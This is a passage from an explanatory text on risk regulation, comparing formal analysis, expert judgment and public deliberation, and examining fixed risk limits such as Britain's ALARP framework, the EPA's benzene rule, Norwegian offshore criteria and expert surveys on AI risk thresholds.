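Repeating the analysis gives people a chance to add options. In the chemical plant example, publishing a first comparison of designs K and L might prompt an engineer elsewhere to propose design M in time for the second round. A first round also shows which uncertainties could change the decision, so the regulator does not pay to study the others.

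Each round takes time, and a company that profits from delay can always ask for another. The regulator can reasonably stop when the improvement a further round might bring would probably not justify holding it. Until then, the regulator may want temporary safety measures.

### Weaknesses of the scoring

The scorers did not represent the people who have to live with such decisions. The three psychologists among the authors studied judgment, including experts' mistakes. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985), for example, used experiments on insurance decisions to study how people protect themselves against rare losses. Keeney was a leading decision analyst and co-author of a standard textbook on decisions with several objectives. This group might naturally score unaided experts low and see promise in formal analysis. They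 may still have been right, but a panel of practising engineers or people living near a plant might have given different scores.

The criteria overlap, and this can change which method wins. A method that exposes its assumptions is easier to evaluate, learn from and check for logical errors, so it can get credit for openness three times. In the invented example with equal weights, formal analysis beats professional judgment by 6.4 to 5.4. If we merge the four criteria on which formal analysis leads into one called "quality of reasoning", and score it as the average of the four, professional judgment wins by 6.7 to 5.6 with equal weights on the resulting four criteria, even though the original scores are the same.

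Adding up scores also lets strength on one criterion make up for failure on another, but a method that nobody can apply is useless, however logical it is. A regulator could avoid this problem by first rejecting any method that falls below a minimum score for practicality and then comparing the rest.

"Formal analysis" includes both cost-benefit analysis and decision analysis, which might deserve different scores. In *Comparative Evaluation*, Merkhofer (1987) examined the formal approaches available for social decisions about risk and found that each had strengths and weaknesses and that none was best in an absolute sense.

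### What later checks of forecasts found

Since 1980, researchers have collected some evidence on how formal analysis performs. They usually compare an agency's forecast of what a regulation would cost or achieve with an estimate made after the regulation took effect.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecast costs with actual costs for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for six. Often the agency had overestimated how much pollution the rule would remove, so it had probably overestimated the benefits too.

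Errors of that kind may not affect the decision. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to each install a $1 million filter, preventing ten deaths in total. If only 60 factories turn out to need one, the cost is $60 million and the filters prevent six deaths. The agency overestimated the total cost by $40 million, but the cost per death prevented is $10 million either way.

In *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, Morgenstern (2018) collected nine case studies with 34 comparisons and counted a forecast as accurate if it was within about 25 percent of the later estimate.

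| Forecast | Too high | Too low | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs (12 comparisons) | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Benefits or effectiveness (22 comparisons) | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Four of the cost forecasts that were too high and four of the accurate benefit forecasts come from one loan programme for sewage works, studied in four states. Morgenstern therefore described only a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits, and warned that the cases might not be typical.

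Some individual errors were very large. In 2013, prices of the credits that fuel companies use to comply with a biofuel rule rose to as much as 1,400 percent above the Environmental Protection Agency's cost estimate, although speculation probably explains part of the increase. A study of a rule against salmonella in eggs could not exclude the possibility that the rule had no effect. In the trading programme for sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, power plants could buy and sell permits to pollute, and a ton of pollution counted the same wherever it came down. One analysis of the year 2002 alone found that the trades moved emissions towards more densely populated areas, and that the damage to health was several billion dollars greater than it would have been without trading.

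Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, looked for the causes of such errors in 28 studies of 13 rules from the same agency. For ten of the 13, companies complied in ways the agency had not expected. Many waterworks removed arsenic with an iron-based material that was still in pilot trials when the agency did its analysis. Some paper mills cut back on bleached products instead of installing all the expected equipment. Railways rebuilt only 6 percent of their long-distance locomotives to meet a new standard, although the agency had expected them to rebuild most. Such errors come from an incomplete list of options, in this case those open to the companies.

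Fraas and colleagues also found that in eight cases the agency had misjudged what would have happened without the rule. For the biofuel rule, it relied on a single forecast that petrol would cost almost twice as much per gallon as ethanol by 2022, but the two prices stayed fairly close. Trying several forecasts would have shown how much its analysis depended on that one.

Forecasts for public investments tend to be wrong in a more harmful direction. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) covers 2,062 projects and reports that forecasters overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs by roughly 50 to 200 percent, depending on the type of project, with no improvement over time. If a project is forecast to return $1.50 for each dollar spent, a 50 percent overestimate means it only breaks even, and a 200 percent overestimate means it returns 50 cents. Projects with usable records may not be typical,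 but errors this large would lead to many mistaken approvals.

The difference between regulations and investments may come from incentives. A project's promoters want approval, so they gain from a low cost estimate. Fraas and colleagues note that a regulatory agency may also want its rule to look worthwhile, but may choose high cost estimates to protect itself in court. Industry will complain about a cost estimate that is too low and has less reason to correct one that is too high. Fraas and colleagues could not test these explanations with their data.

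All this evidence concerns only one of the three methods. To show that formal analysis is worse than professional judgment, researchers would need to know what experts would have decided about the same rules without it. The tests of engineers' and doctors' calibration and the studies of recalled medical devices involved different questions. Researchers have also mostly checked familiar kinds of regulation, especially of power plants, which report detailed data. A few years of experience cannot confirm an estimate that a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year.

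There is no agreed test of success. In *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses*, Harrington and Morgenstern distinguish the quality of an analysis as a document from the accuracy of its predictions. An analysis can do well on one and badly on the other, as when a well-argued report contains a poor forecast. Neither test directly measures whether the analysis led to a better option, which is what matters most to a regulator.

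Governments seldom collect the evidence. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, only seven of its 38 members require periodic evaluations of all primary laws after they take effect. Another four require them for all major laws, 13 for some laws, and 14 for none. The organisation warns that politics may then determine which laws governments evaluate.

Kay and Migueis suggest that agencies plan how to evaluate a rule while writing it. An agency can apply a rule to some firms before others, or only to firms above a certain size, and compare the two groups. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission introduced decimal share prices in stages, which let researchers measure the effect on trading costs. Staging a rule works best for measuring effects that appear quickly, because the comparison group is soon covered too, and its firms may change their behaviour even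 before then.

An agency could test the methods themselves in a similar way. It could take 200 comparable decisions, such as which ageing dams to repair first, and randomly assign half to engineers working by their usual standards and half to engineers who also have a formal analysis. After ten years it could compare the money spent and the defects that inspectors found. Dam failures would be too rare to show which method works better, but the results would be better evidence than five researchers' scores.

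## Combining analysis with public deliberation

A trial with 200 dams could show which method finds more defects for the money, but not how much a town should pay to avoid a death or whether the people living below a dam should help decide. Every method relies on somebody's values to settle such questions, and people who reject those values have little reason to accept the result, however careful the calculation. Public deliberation is meant to give them a fair part in the choice, which may make them more willing to accept the result.

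### Judging more than the risk

In 1978 Lord Rothschild, a British scientist and former government adviser, proposed an index of risks to tell the public when to worry. He suggested the annual chance of dying on British roads, then about 1 in 7,500, as the threshold. Otway and von Winterfeldt (1982), in *Risk Management and Acceptable Risk Criteria*, argued that such proposals are wrong about what people are judging. They cited a study in which people rated the riskiness of 30 technologies and activities and estimated how many deaths each causes in an average year. The group that rated nuclear power the riskiest also gave it the lowest death toll. These people already believed that reactors cause very few deaths in an average year, so telling them this would not have changed their minds.

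Some of people's other concerns were about the kind of harm, such as whether it could be catastrophic or affect later generations. Others had little to do with safety, such as whether a technology would make people dependent on a small technical elite, require special police powers or strengthen big business. Someone could therefore reject a technology with practically no physical risk for reasons that Otway and von Winterfeldt considered perfectly valid.

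The options argument also applies to the institutions that run a technology, since they are part of the option. After the Three Mile Island accident, the utility wanted to release radioactive krypton gas from the damaged reactor building. Neighbours did not believe assurances that the risk was minor. The governor of Pennsylvania consulted two environmental organisations that represented the opponents, and approved the release once they were satisfied. The gas was still as radioactive, but people the opponents trusted had looked into the release.

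In the same volume, Chauncey Starr and Chris Whipple hoped that numerical limits would increase confidence in regulators by centring debate on the estimated risk. That could work where physical harm is the main concern. Otway and von Winterfeldt's evidence describes how people judge technologies, but it does not prove that a regulator should give weight to every concern. For example, an official might reasonably leave concerns about the power of big business to competition law. But someone has to decide which concerns count, and a risk estimate cannot settle that question.

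Often no single person is in charge of the choice. John Lathrop studied a dispute over where to put a liquefied natural gas terminal on the California coast. Several institutions commissioned their own risk analyses, and after nearly a decade no site had approval. Lathrop could not tell whose trade-offs an analyst should have used, "or even to whom the analysis should be delivered".

### How the process works

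The US National Research Council's *Understanding Risk* (1996) proposed an analytic-deliberative process, in which technical analysis and discussion among affected parties shape each other in repeated rounds. It defined analysis as the use of rigorous, replicable methods that experts in a field have agreed on, and deliberation as any process in which people raise issues and consider them together, including by arguing and negotiating.

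Many agencies assumed that experts should establish the facts before the public discussed what to do. The Council objected that by then the analysts have already decided which options and harms to study. In Chester, Pennsylvania, a poor and mostly Black city with two oil refineries and a waste incinerator, a company proposed a plant to clean contaminated soil. State officials planned to estimate how much risk the plant would add. Residents replied that they already had more than their share of pollution, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency agreed to study the city's total exposure instead. The added risk might have looked small on its own, and a more precise estimate of it would not have addressed the residents' objection.

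To decide who should take part, an agency can ask who has useful knowledge, who might be affected without knowing it, and who would have good reason to be angry if left out. Some people need to attend in person. Farm workers, for instance, know how growers apply a pesticide in practice, which may differ from the label. Children and future generations can take part only through representatives. The Council wanted broad discussion of the rules for handling routine cases, but not a public meeting for every routine permit.

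A model that Ortwin Renn and colleagues used in Western Europe, for example to choose sites for landfills, shows how the two halves can fit together:

1. *Interest groups* name the options and everything they care about. They need not agree, since any outcome that one of them raises goes on the list.
2. *Technical experts* estimate how each option would affect each outcome. They give estimates individually, discuss them and then revise them. Their report records where they still disagree, and some of them explain their differences on video.
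3. *Randomly chosen citizens* watch the videos, question experts, ask for more analysis if they need it and recommend an option.

The citizens do not have to agree on a single summary of the science. Ideally, the agency has promised in advance to follow their recommendation if it is feasible.

The Council also made the organisation in charge responsible for ending each round, and advised it to get the participants' consent at the start to a deadline or voting rule. The voting rule might be a majority vote, a veto for each member, or a "half veto", under which any two members can block a proposal. A round should continue while people still have relevant information to add or have not had a fair hearing, but it can end without everyone agreeing. The organisation can reopen the question if new evidence arrives.

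### Chlorine in drinking water, from start to finish

Waterworks add chlorine to kill microbes. The chlorine reacts with natural organic matter in the water, and some of the resulting by-products can cause cancer. In 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency was legally required to propose limits by the following June. It brought together the groups with the most at stake, including water utilities and environmental organisations, to negotiate a rule.

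The agency had framed the problem as a trade-off between two risks. Less chlorine would mean fewer by-products but more microbes, while other disinfectants might create by-products that nobody had studied. On this view, the committee only had to choose the maximum level of each by-product. Some members wanted a different kind of option, in which waterworks would remove organic matter before adding chlorine, or keep it out of reservoirs by protecting the surrounding land. Waterworks would then need less chlorine and could avoid much of the trade-off.

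The committee asked its technical advisers for help, and they organised a workshop where 23 specialists covered health risks, treatment methods, costs and models. Some returned later to answer new questions. Their data suggested that protecting the land would help but not be enough. The committee members never agreed on how to define the problem, but they did agree on what a good solution should achieve, including affordable water and protection for especially vulnerable people. In the end they proposed both limits on by-products and measures to reduce the organic matter, a combination nobody had expected.

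One important party had refused to join the negotiation and, according to the Council, persuaded the Senate to pass amendments that overrode the agreement in its own favour. But in 1996 Congress affirmed the negotiators' strategy, and a second negotiation followed in 1997. The agency issued the Stage 1 Disinfectants and Disinfection Byproducts Rule in December 1998. The rule lowered the limit for trihalomethanes, a major group of by-products, from 100 to 80 micrograms per litre, and required many waterworks to remove more organic matter.

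GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reported that the rule would cost an estimated $701 million a year and that the agency found the benefits hard to quantify. At $7 million per death avoided, the rule would have to prevent about 100 deaths a year for its benefits to match its cost. Nobody could show that it would, so the choice depended heavily on how the participants weighed a possible cancer risk against higher water bills.

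AMWA, an association of large water utilities, later joined another utility group and two environmental organisations in asking for the next revision to follow the same procedure. They credited the procedure with better health protection and avoiding drawn-out litigation. These groups were praising their own work, but they are frequent opponents, so their agreement is some evidence that both sides found the process fair. The chlorine industry still sued over the agency's goal of zero for chloroform, one of the by-products, and won in 2000, although the goal was not binding and the enforceable limits stayed in place.

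### Whether participation improves decisions

In 1996 the National Research Council admitted that there was little systematic knowledge about what works in public participation, because agencies rarely evaluated their own efforts. Three federal agencies later asked it to review the evidence. Its report, *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008), concluded that participation, when done well, improves the quality of decisions and makes the people affected more likely to regard them as legitimate. It can do more harm than good when an agency does it badly. The Federation of American Scientists (2008) quoted the panel's warning that token participation backfires in the long run, and its requirement that agencies have a "commitment to use the process to inform their actions".

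The words "when done correctly" could make the conclusion true by definition if reviewers call a process good because they like the decision it led to. Checking for a commitment to use the results is a better test, since anyone can do it before the outcome is known.

Thomas Beierle (2002) examined 239 published case studies of public involvement in American environmental decisions. He found evidence in most of them that the participants had improved on the existing situation, and the more intensive processes tended to do better. However, researchers may prefer to write up successes, and few case studies can show what the agency would have decided alone.

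Comparisons with ordinary rulemaking are less encouraging. Cary Coglianese (1997) found that negotiation saved the Environmental Protection Agency little time and that half of its 12 completed negotiated rules led to lawsuits, compared with about a quarter of its rules overall. Agencies may have chosen to negotiate the more contentious rules, and Philip Harter, an early advocate of the procedure, disputed how Coglianese counted both the time and the lawsuits. Still, this record gives an agency little reason to expect that negotiation will prevent lawsuits.

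Sometimes the participants' influence is easy to see. In 1989 the Florida Power Corporation was looking for a place to build a coal-fired power station, and its staff and consultants narrowed the search to 172 areas. An advisory group of community leaders then added a criterion that was not on the company's list, asking it to build near land that people had already disturbed so as to spare untouched areas. According to the Council, this criterion strongly influenced the ranking, and company staff moved their own judgments closer to the group's. Successive rounds cut the list to 61 sites, then 21, then six, then one preferred site and two alternatives. But the company had already decided to build a coal-fired station, so the group could only help choose the site and could not choose to save electricity instead.

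### Delay, capture and secrecy

Critics complain that participation is slow, and delay can lead to deaths. In the chemical plant example, an old plant would cause 20 deaths over 30 years if left as it is, so six months of discussion would add at most about 0.33 expected deaths. If the discussion has a one in ten chance of finding design M, which would replace L, it avoids 0.75 expected deaths, and the delay is worth it. If the engineers had already searched thoroughly and the chance of a new design were one in 100, the delay would not be worth it. Agreeing on a deadline at the start limits deliberate delay.

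Organised interests can also take over a process. A chemical company can send lawyers and toxicologists to every meeting, while a neighbour may have to take a day off work to attend. An agency can pay for the neighbour's travel and for advice from an expert she trusts. These payments do less to limit the organiser's power to choose the question. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the 2008 panel considered this power critical. Participants should therefore be able to add options, as the members of the drinking-water committee did.

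People who volunteer for public meetings are seldom typical of the public. Choosing citizens by lot helps, but a small panel can easily miss a minority. If farm workers make up 3 percent of a population, a random panel of 25 has a 47 percent chance of including none. An agency deciding about pesticides would do better to reserve seats for farm workers, or to hear from them before the panel meets.

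Secrecy is a harder problem because a company cannot publish the details of a security flaw or of how its AI system might help someone make a weapon. The Federation of American Scientists suggested that the 2008 findings might also apply to security policy, with some adjustments. One possible adjustment is to let a few cleared reviewers check the evidence while a public panel sees only the range of estimates and decides which option it would choose at each level of risk. The public would then have to trust the reviewers, so it should help choose them.

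A citizen panel can say how much an accident matters without calculating the chance of one. Citizens can learn a good deal by questioning specialists who disagree. If the specialists can't resolve their dispute, citizens can't either, but they can still say which option they would prefer while it continues.

Even a good process may change nothing. California ran a long, expensive project with broad participation to set its environmental priorities. Some trade organisations objected that the project gave weight to values and anxieties at the expense of science, and the governor rejected the project's approach almost immediately.

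### What experts said about AI thresholds

A threshold for AI is a predefined point beyond which a developer has to take further precautions. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts how such thresholds should work. Of the 379 people they invited, 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statements covered 13 topics, including who should set thresholds, how to justify them and what should happen when a system exceeds one.

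| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies should examine a system further before deploying it if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |
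| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts wanted several parties to share the decision, and they preferred stakeholder panels to the four other arrangements they considered. Among six groups that might contribute, they ranked academic and research institutions first and the public last. Of four ways to justify a risk threshold, they gave cost-benefit analysis the most support and people's preferences the least. This is odd, because a cost-benefit analysis has to get its values from people's preferences or from someone's guess at them.

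Their opposition to a single threshold only weakly supports the options argument, because many of them wanted separate thresholds for different harms, and each of those could still be a fixed number.

Experts from private companies were more sceptical of some rules. They averaged −0.17 on using the amount of computing power used in training to select systems for further scrutiny, while everyone else averaged 0.79. The size of this gap is very uncertain. The published averages for the comparison are all multiples of 1/12 for the private sector and 1/33 for the others, which suggests that as few as 12 and 33 people were included.

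The sample was not random. Most of the invitations went to a network of OECD advisers and the rest to prominent AI researchers. Of the respondents who gave their location, 31 percent lived in the United States and 16 percent in the United Kingdom. The questionnaire had no question about whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it may have implied that they are.

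A public consultation also ran on the OECD's AI website from 26 July to 1 October 2024, with six open questions. It drew 45 participants, at least three of whom had also answered the expert survey. They recommended 79 publications and other resources, nearly half of them academic papers, so they were not typical members of the public. Twenty-five participants called computing power an imperfect proxy for risk. Thirteen discussed thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm, but one participant objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Eight wanted public consultation to help set thresholds, and 12 wanted expert assessment.

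### Asking citizens about AI risk

Some AI companies have consulted broader groups. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. In the same year Meta and Stanford University brought together more than 1,500 people from four countries to discuss chatbots in small groups and question experts. Participants in both exercises considered how a chatbot should behave, but were not asked how large a chance of catastrophe a company may take.

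A panel could answer that question more easily if it were asked to choose between options rather than to give a number. In the earlier launch example, the highest risk at which a company should launch at once fell from 0.20 to 0.02 percent when a catastrophe counted as ten times worse. A panel could say how bad it considers a catastrophe, then hear from some experts who put the risk at 0.01 percent and others who put it at 2 percent. Under either limit, the decision would depend on which experts are right, so the panel might ask for more tests before it recommends anything.

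The company would have to promise in advance to follow the panel's recommendation. Otherwise it could ignore the panel, as California's governor ignored the state's project. Even with that promise, a panel convened by one company could only choose among that company's options. It could recommend that the company wait, but only governments could require all developers to do so.

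## Why regulators set fixed limits, and how they combine them with balancing

Deliberation takes months, and an agency may have thousands of plants to regulate. Many agencies therefore set fixed limits on risk and weigh costs against benefits only once a plant is within the limit.

### What a fixed limit offers

A company that knows the limit before it designs a plant can budget for meeting it. If the regulator compares options only after seeing the design, the company may have to redesign the plant partway through the project.

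A limit is also easy to enforce when it applies to something an inspector can measure. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 guide to how Britain's Health and Safety Executive makes decisions, describes such limits for harmful substances in workplace air. An inspector could check them with an air sample, but would have had to study all the alternatives to find out whether a factory had chosen its best option.

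A limit protects each person, however much everyone else gains from the risk. Suppose a process earns a factory £50 million a year but gives one maintenance worker a 1 in 10 chance of dying each year, and protecting the worker would cost £200,000 a year. At £1 million per death avoided, HSE's benchmark in 2001, the protection is worth only £100,000 a year, so a cost-benefit analysis would not justify it. A limit of 1 in 1,000 a year would forbid exposing the worker to that risk. HSE traces such limits to the premise that everyone has "unconditional rights to certain levels of protection".

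People can also agree more easily on how much protection a neighbour deserves before they know who will own a plant and who will live beside it. Once the plant exists, its owner has money at stake and changes cost more. In the chemical plant example, the cost of converting a finished plant to design M gave the company a reason to build first and discuss safety later. That reason disappears if the company knows it will have to meet the limit whatever the conversion costs.

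Finally, a limit leaves less room for analysts to slant the result in a project's favour. If a promoter's analysts overstate the number of customers, the benefit to each customer and the plant's working life by 20 percent each, a project that returns 60 pence per pound appears to return £1.04, though no single error looks outrageous. None of these three numbers matters under a limit on risk. The analysts could still understate the risk itself, as NASA's managers did with the shuttle, so slanted analysis is less of a problem with a limit on measured pollution than with a limit on a calculated probability.

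### The British framework

Sir Frank Layfield, the inspector at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk for the public and Parliament to debate. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 and later extended to other industries. HSE distinguishes tolerable risks, which people expect someone to keep reducing, from acceptable ones, which they are content to leave roughly as they are.

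A regulator applies the framework in three steps:

1. *Upper limit.* If the risk is above this limit, the operator must reduce it or stop the activity, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue.
2. *Broadly acceptable level.* If the risk is below this level, the regulator does not usually press for more, although the operator must still take any reasonably practicable precautions.
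3. *ALARP.* If the risk is between the two, the operator must make it as low as reasonably practicable.

The figures are annual risks of death for one person:

| Person exposed | Upper limit | Broadly acceptable level |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Member of the public, new nuclear power station | 1 in 100,000 (a benchmark) | 1 in a million |

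HSE based the limit for workers on the risks they already tolerated. The highest risk that any large group ordinarily accepted was about 1 in 1,000, and only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. For the public, HSE divided that figure by ten, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. Basing limits on existing risks in this way is bootstrapping, and it has the usual weaknesses of that method.

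The upper limits are also generous. Someone exposed to risk at the limit for 40 years would have about a 4 percent chance of being killed. HSE acknowledged in 2001 that the limits "rarely bite". In construction, for example, the actual risk in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000. Most of the protection therefore has to come from ALARP.

HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 per year. That figure comes from Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

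### Gross disproportion and a worked case

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a safety measure has to be worth at least what it costs. Under ALARP, the operator must adopt the measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Court of Appeal set this test in 1949 in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, after a mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner.

HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. The second example omits the explosion's probability. If it is one in a million per year and the plant will run for 25 years, the spending prevents an expected 0.00375 deaths, at a cost of about £267 million per death prevented.

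The courts have not said how large a disproportion counts as gross, and HSE has no formula for it. As a rule of thumb, its nuclear inspectors started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, they used 2 when the risk was low and 10 when it was high. Operators seldom need to do this calculation, because following established good practice usually satisfies the law. They cannot use a calculation to avoid good practice unless their alternative is at least as effective.

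HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through a chemical plant that has 25 years left to run and a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year. An explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. Even someone certain to die in it would face an annual risk of only 1 in 100,000, so the plant is between the two levels and ALARP applies. HSE multiplies the number of casualties by the value of preventing each one, the annual chance and the 25 years:

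| Harm | People | Value of preventing each case (2003) | Expected loss over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

HSE considers a gross disproportion factor above 10 unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. Without the factor, the maximum would be about £9,300. A factor of 10 in effect raises the price of avoiding a death from £1.3 million to £13 million.

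The answer still depends on how the company lists its options. Suppose a £30,000 valve would remove 80 percent of the risk, and a £40,000 detector would then remove the rest. The valve prevents about £7,400 of expected loss and costs four times that, so the company must install it. The detector prevents about £1,900 and costs more than 21 times that, so the company can refuse it. But if an inspector treats the two as a single £70,000 package, the package costs only 7.5 times its benefit, and the company has to buy both. Judging each addition separately is sounder, since the detector's benefit is the same either way.

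### When limits turn into targets

In November 2025 a British government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton complained that ALARP had become a ratchet in the nuclear industry. Its report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, traces part of the problem to the broadly acceptable level. The Office for Nuclear Regulation converts an annual risk of one in a million into a radiation dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year, less than a hundredth of what the average person in Britain receives, mostly from natural and medical sources. Inspectors are supposed to stop pressing for improvements at this level, but the taskforce found that they and the companies treated it as a target. In 2006 the regulator's predecessor had lowered the dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the danger had hardly changed.

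One reactor designer added expensive filters that, according to the taskforce, reduced emissions by a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. On the usual assumption of a 5 percent risk of death per sievert, this lowers a neighbour's annual risk by about 1 in 200 million. Even if 100,000 people received the full reduction for 60 years, the filters would prevent 0.03 expected deaths.

The taskforce also objected that regulators could not consider what a reactor replaces. It estimated that each of the two reactors under construction at Hinkley Point could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by reducing how much gas Britain burns. An inspector who compares a reactor with and without an extra filter leaves out the harm from burning gas while the reactor is delayed.

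The taskforce wanted to keep the limits but have the government define them, because they express how society values risks and benefits. It also wanted risks below the broadly acceptable level to be treated as ALARP unless there were compelling reasons not to, which would make the lower level more of a fixed rule than before. Finally, it wanted to replace "gross disproportion" with a test of what is proportionate. If courts took that to mean that costs may not exceed benefits, the chemical company could refuse even the £30,000 valve.

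The UK government kept the framework and the legal dose limits in its reply, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026). It promised an expert panel by June 2026 to clarify the framework's terms for the nuclear industry, and a legal definition of "grossly disproportionate". *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that some of the clarifications were more than 90 days late by the end of September. The regulator was meanwhile revising the principles its inspectors use to assess safety, and expected to publish them in December, according to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (nuclear-news, 2026).

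### Vinyl chloride and benzene

The United States arrived at a similar combination through a lawsuit over vinyl chloride, a gas that is used to make PVC plastic and can cause a rare liver cancer. The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit such pollutants with an "ample margin of safety". Taken literally, that could have meant no emissions, since a carcinogen may have no completely safe dose. In 1976 the EPA instead required the emission cuts that the best available technology could achieve, and in 1985 it withdrew a proposal to go further. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued.

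In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA must first decide what level is safe, without considering cost. "Safe" did not have to mean free of risk, since few people would call driving a car unsafe. The agency could consider cost and feasibility only afterwards, when deciding how much extra safety margin to require. Fischhoff thought the court seemed to want a standard that the public would endorse if everyone fully understood it.

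The EPA's survey of existing standards had found no level of risk that was acceptable in all cases, but the agency still had to make a decision. In 1988 it asked for comments on four approaches. It could judge each case separately, allow each type of source to cause at most one cancer case a year, or limit the most exposed person's lifetime risk to either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. Its 1989 rule for benzene combined several of these ideas in two steps:

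1. *Acceptable risk.* The EPA presumes that the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk should be no higher than about 1 in 10,000. It ignores cost at this step, but can depart from the figure because of other health information, such as how many people are exposed and how uncertain the estimate is.
2. *Ample margin of safety.* The EPA then considers cost and feasibility, and tries to bring as many people as possible below a lifetime risk of about 1 in a million.

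Suppose a plant gives its most exposed neighbour a lifetime cancer risk of 3 in 10,000. Under the first step, the plant would normally have to cut that risk to about 1 in 10,000, even if doing so cost $200 million per cancer case avoided. Under the second step, the EPA could require a further cut that cost $2 million per case and reject one that cost $200 million.

Congress preserved this approach when it rewrote the Clean Air Act in 1990, and an appeals court upheld the EPA's use of it in 2008. The agency was still using it in 2024, when it tightened limits on ethylene oxide and chloroprene from chemical plants. The Act also lets a president exempt plants for national security reasons if the necessary technology is unavailable. In July 2025 President Trump used this power to give some chemical plants two more years to comply.

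The American figure of 1 in 10,000 covers a lifetime, while the British upper limit for the public is 1 in 10,000 per year, about 70 times as high over 70 years. British operators must usually keep risks far below this limit to satisfy ALARP, so the higher limit does not mean that people living near their sites face 70 times the risk.

### The dispute in Norwegian offshore oil

The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate required each oil operator to set its own acceptance criteria, or maximum probabilities for certain accidents, and also to keep risk as low as possible. Vatn gives examples in *A discussion of the acceptable risk problem*. An operator might limit the yearly chance of an accident that kills five or more people, or the chance that an accident blocks every escape route from the centre of a platform within an hour.

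Vatn thinks the industry has paid too much attention to these criteria and too little to weighing costs and benefits once a design meets them. Vatn also thinks operators often choose criteria rather arbitrarily and would do better to replace some of them with explicit trade-offs. Having many criteria also makes it more likely that one will exclude a good design.

For example, suppose an operator decides that an accident may block all the escape routes at most once in 10,000 years. A platform with 100 people always on board meets this criterion if it would have such an accident once in 20,000 years. A remotely operated platform that would have one every 5,000 years fails it, even if the only people ever on board are ten maintenance workers who are there 5 percent of the time. The crewed platform would trap 0.005 people a year on average and the remotely operated one 0.0001, so the platform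 that fails the criterion is 50 times safer by this measure.

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, went further than Vatn. In 2005 he and Jan Erik Vinnem proposed managing offshore risk without preset acceptance criteria. They argued that such criteria lead engineers to focus on showing that a design complies, when they should be looking for a better one. This is most likely when the criteria are loose enough for an ordinary design to meet.

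Without any limit, however, an operator short of money can argue that every improvement costs too much. In 2012 Eirik Abrahamsen and Aven argued that if there are to be such criteria, the authorities should define them, because a company does not bear all the losses from an accident. A company that writes its own criterion can choose one that its preferred design already meets, so the criterion does little to settle values before interests are at stake.

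Companies and regulators also need a way to compare an uncertain estimate with a limit. Vatn would use the average. Suppose experts see a 90 percent chance that a platform's accident risk is 1 in 100,000 per year and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 2,000. The average is about 1 in 17,000, which meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, although there is a 10 percent chance that the true risk is five times the limit. A regulator who wanted 95 percent confidence that the risk met the limit would reject the platform.

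### Limits as rules chosen among rules

British and American regulators often set their fixed limits by considering options, even though these limits seem to contradict the options argument because benefits are not supposed to outweigh them. HSE adopted the stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear power stations partly because new stations could generally achieve it. It set maximum levels for some chemicals in workplace air according to what was reasonably practicable in the jobs where exposure was hardest to control. Behrens and Özcan found in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that government agencies in the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries commonly weigh a technology's advantages against its dangers when they define acceptable risk.

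HSE also applies different limits to similar risks when the options differ. It advises against building most new housing near a chemical plant if the annual risk of death there would be above 10 in a million, but its upper limit for people already living beside a plant is 100 in a million. Making an existing plant ten times safer may cost far more than refusing permission for new houses.

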